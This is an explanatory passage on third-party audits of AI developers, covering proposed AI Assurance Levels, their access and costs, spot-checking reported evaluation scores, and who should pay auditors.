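Checking one score is usually a small part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety and security. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and can be more confident in its own conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who carries it out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
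| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with a few internal documents | One evaluation group or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Part of the models' internals, samples of test logs, computing records and staff interviews | Accredited evaluators, with specialist subcontractors where necessary | $1 million or more |
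| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals of all models, and any process or decision | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that can inspect their work | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

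Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Several contributors work for evaluation groups that could benefit from more demand for audits, though they also know the work well.

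Repeating a random sample of the developer's runs fits AAL-2, where auditors reproduce some of the company's internal tests. At $300 a run, 119 rechecks would add less than 4% to a budget of $1 million, while 2,952 would nearly double it. An AAL-2 audit can find careless work and selectively reported results, but it relies on the assumption that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors. A random spot check doesn't need that assumption for the one number it tests, provided the developer can't predict the sample. An AAL-2 audit could therefore give strong evidence for the 70% score but only moderate evidence about the company's other claims.

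Finding runs the developer left out requires a much higher level. AAL-3 auditors track the company's computing closely enough to find large undisclosed training runs, but they could still miss 77 dropped test runs. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect even fairly small hidden uses of a model, and it depends on technology that isn't ready.

An audit also loses value as the product changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse or lose its rating when one of them changes. If a developer released six new versions a year, repeating the 119 rechecks for each version would cost $214,200 a year at $300 a run. The developer would also have to repeat its own long test each time.

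### Who should pay

AI evaluation groups currently depend on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR says in its *Evaluation reports* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it free use of their models.

Couteau and colleagues want the developer to bear the cost of producing the evidence. They imagine it starting the audit itself and showing the certificate to customers or regulators. But the developer then also chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again may avoid unwelcome findings, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a case where this incentive led to "rubber stamping".

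In other industries, auditors limit this pressure by keeping each client's fees below about 10% or 15% of their annual total. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so an auditor that specialises in them may never find that many clients.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to separate the auditor's income from the company it audits, and they require this at AAL-3. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers, so it may give too little attention to a catastrophe that exceeds the policy's limit. A regulator could instead pay auditors from a common fund, or an industry body could collect a levy from all developers. Customers in high-stakes industries might also contribute. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on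 how well these arrangements work and do not recommend a particular one.

For a score such as 70%, the developer can safely pay for the long test, because the rechecks protect the evaluator against false results no matter who paid for the test. It is riskier for the developer to pay the auditor's fee, which could influence how hard the auditor looks and what it reports. An insurer or a common fund could pay that fee and the $35,700 for the rechecks, while the developer paid the other $3.5 million.
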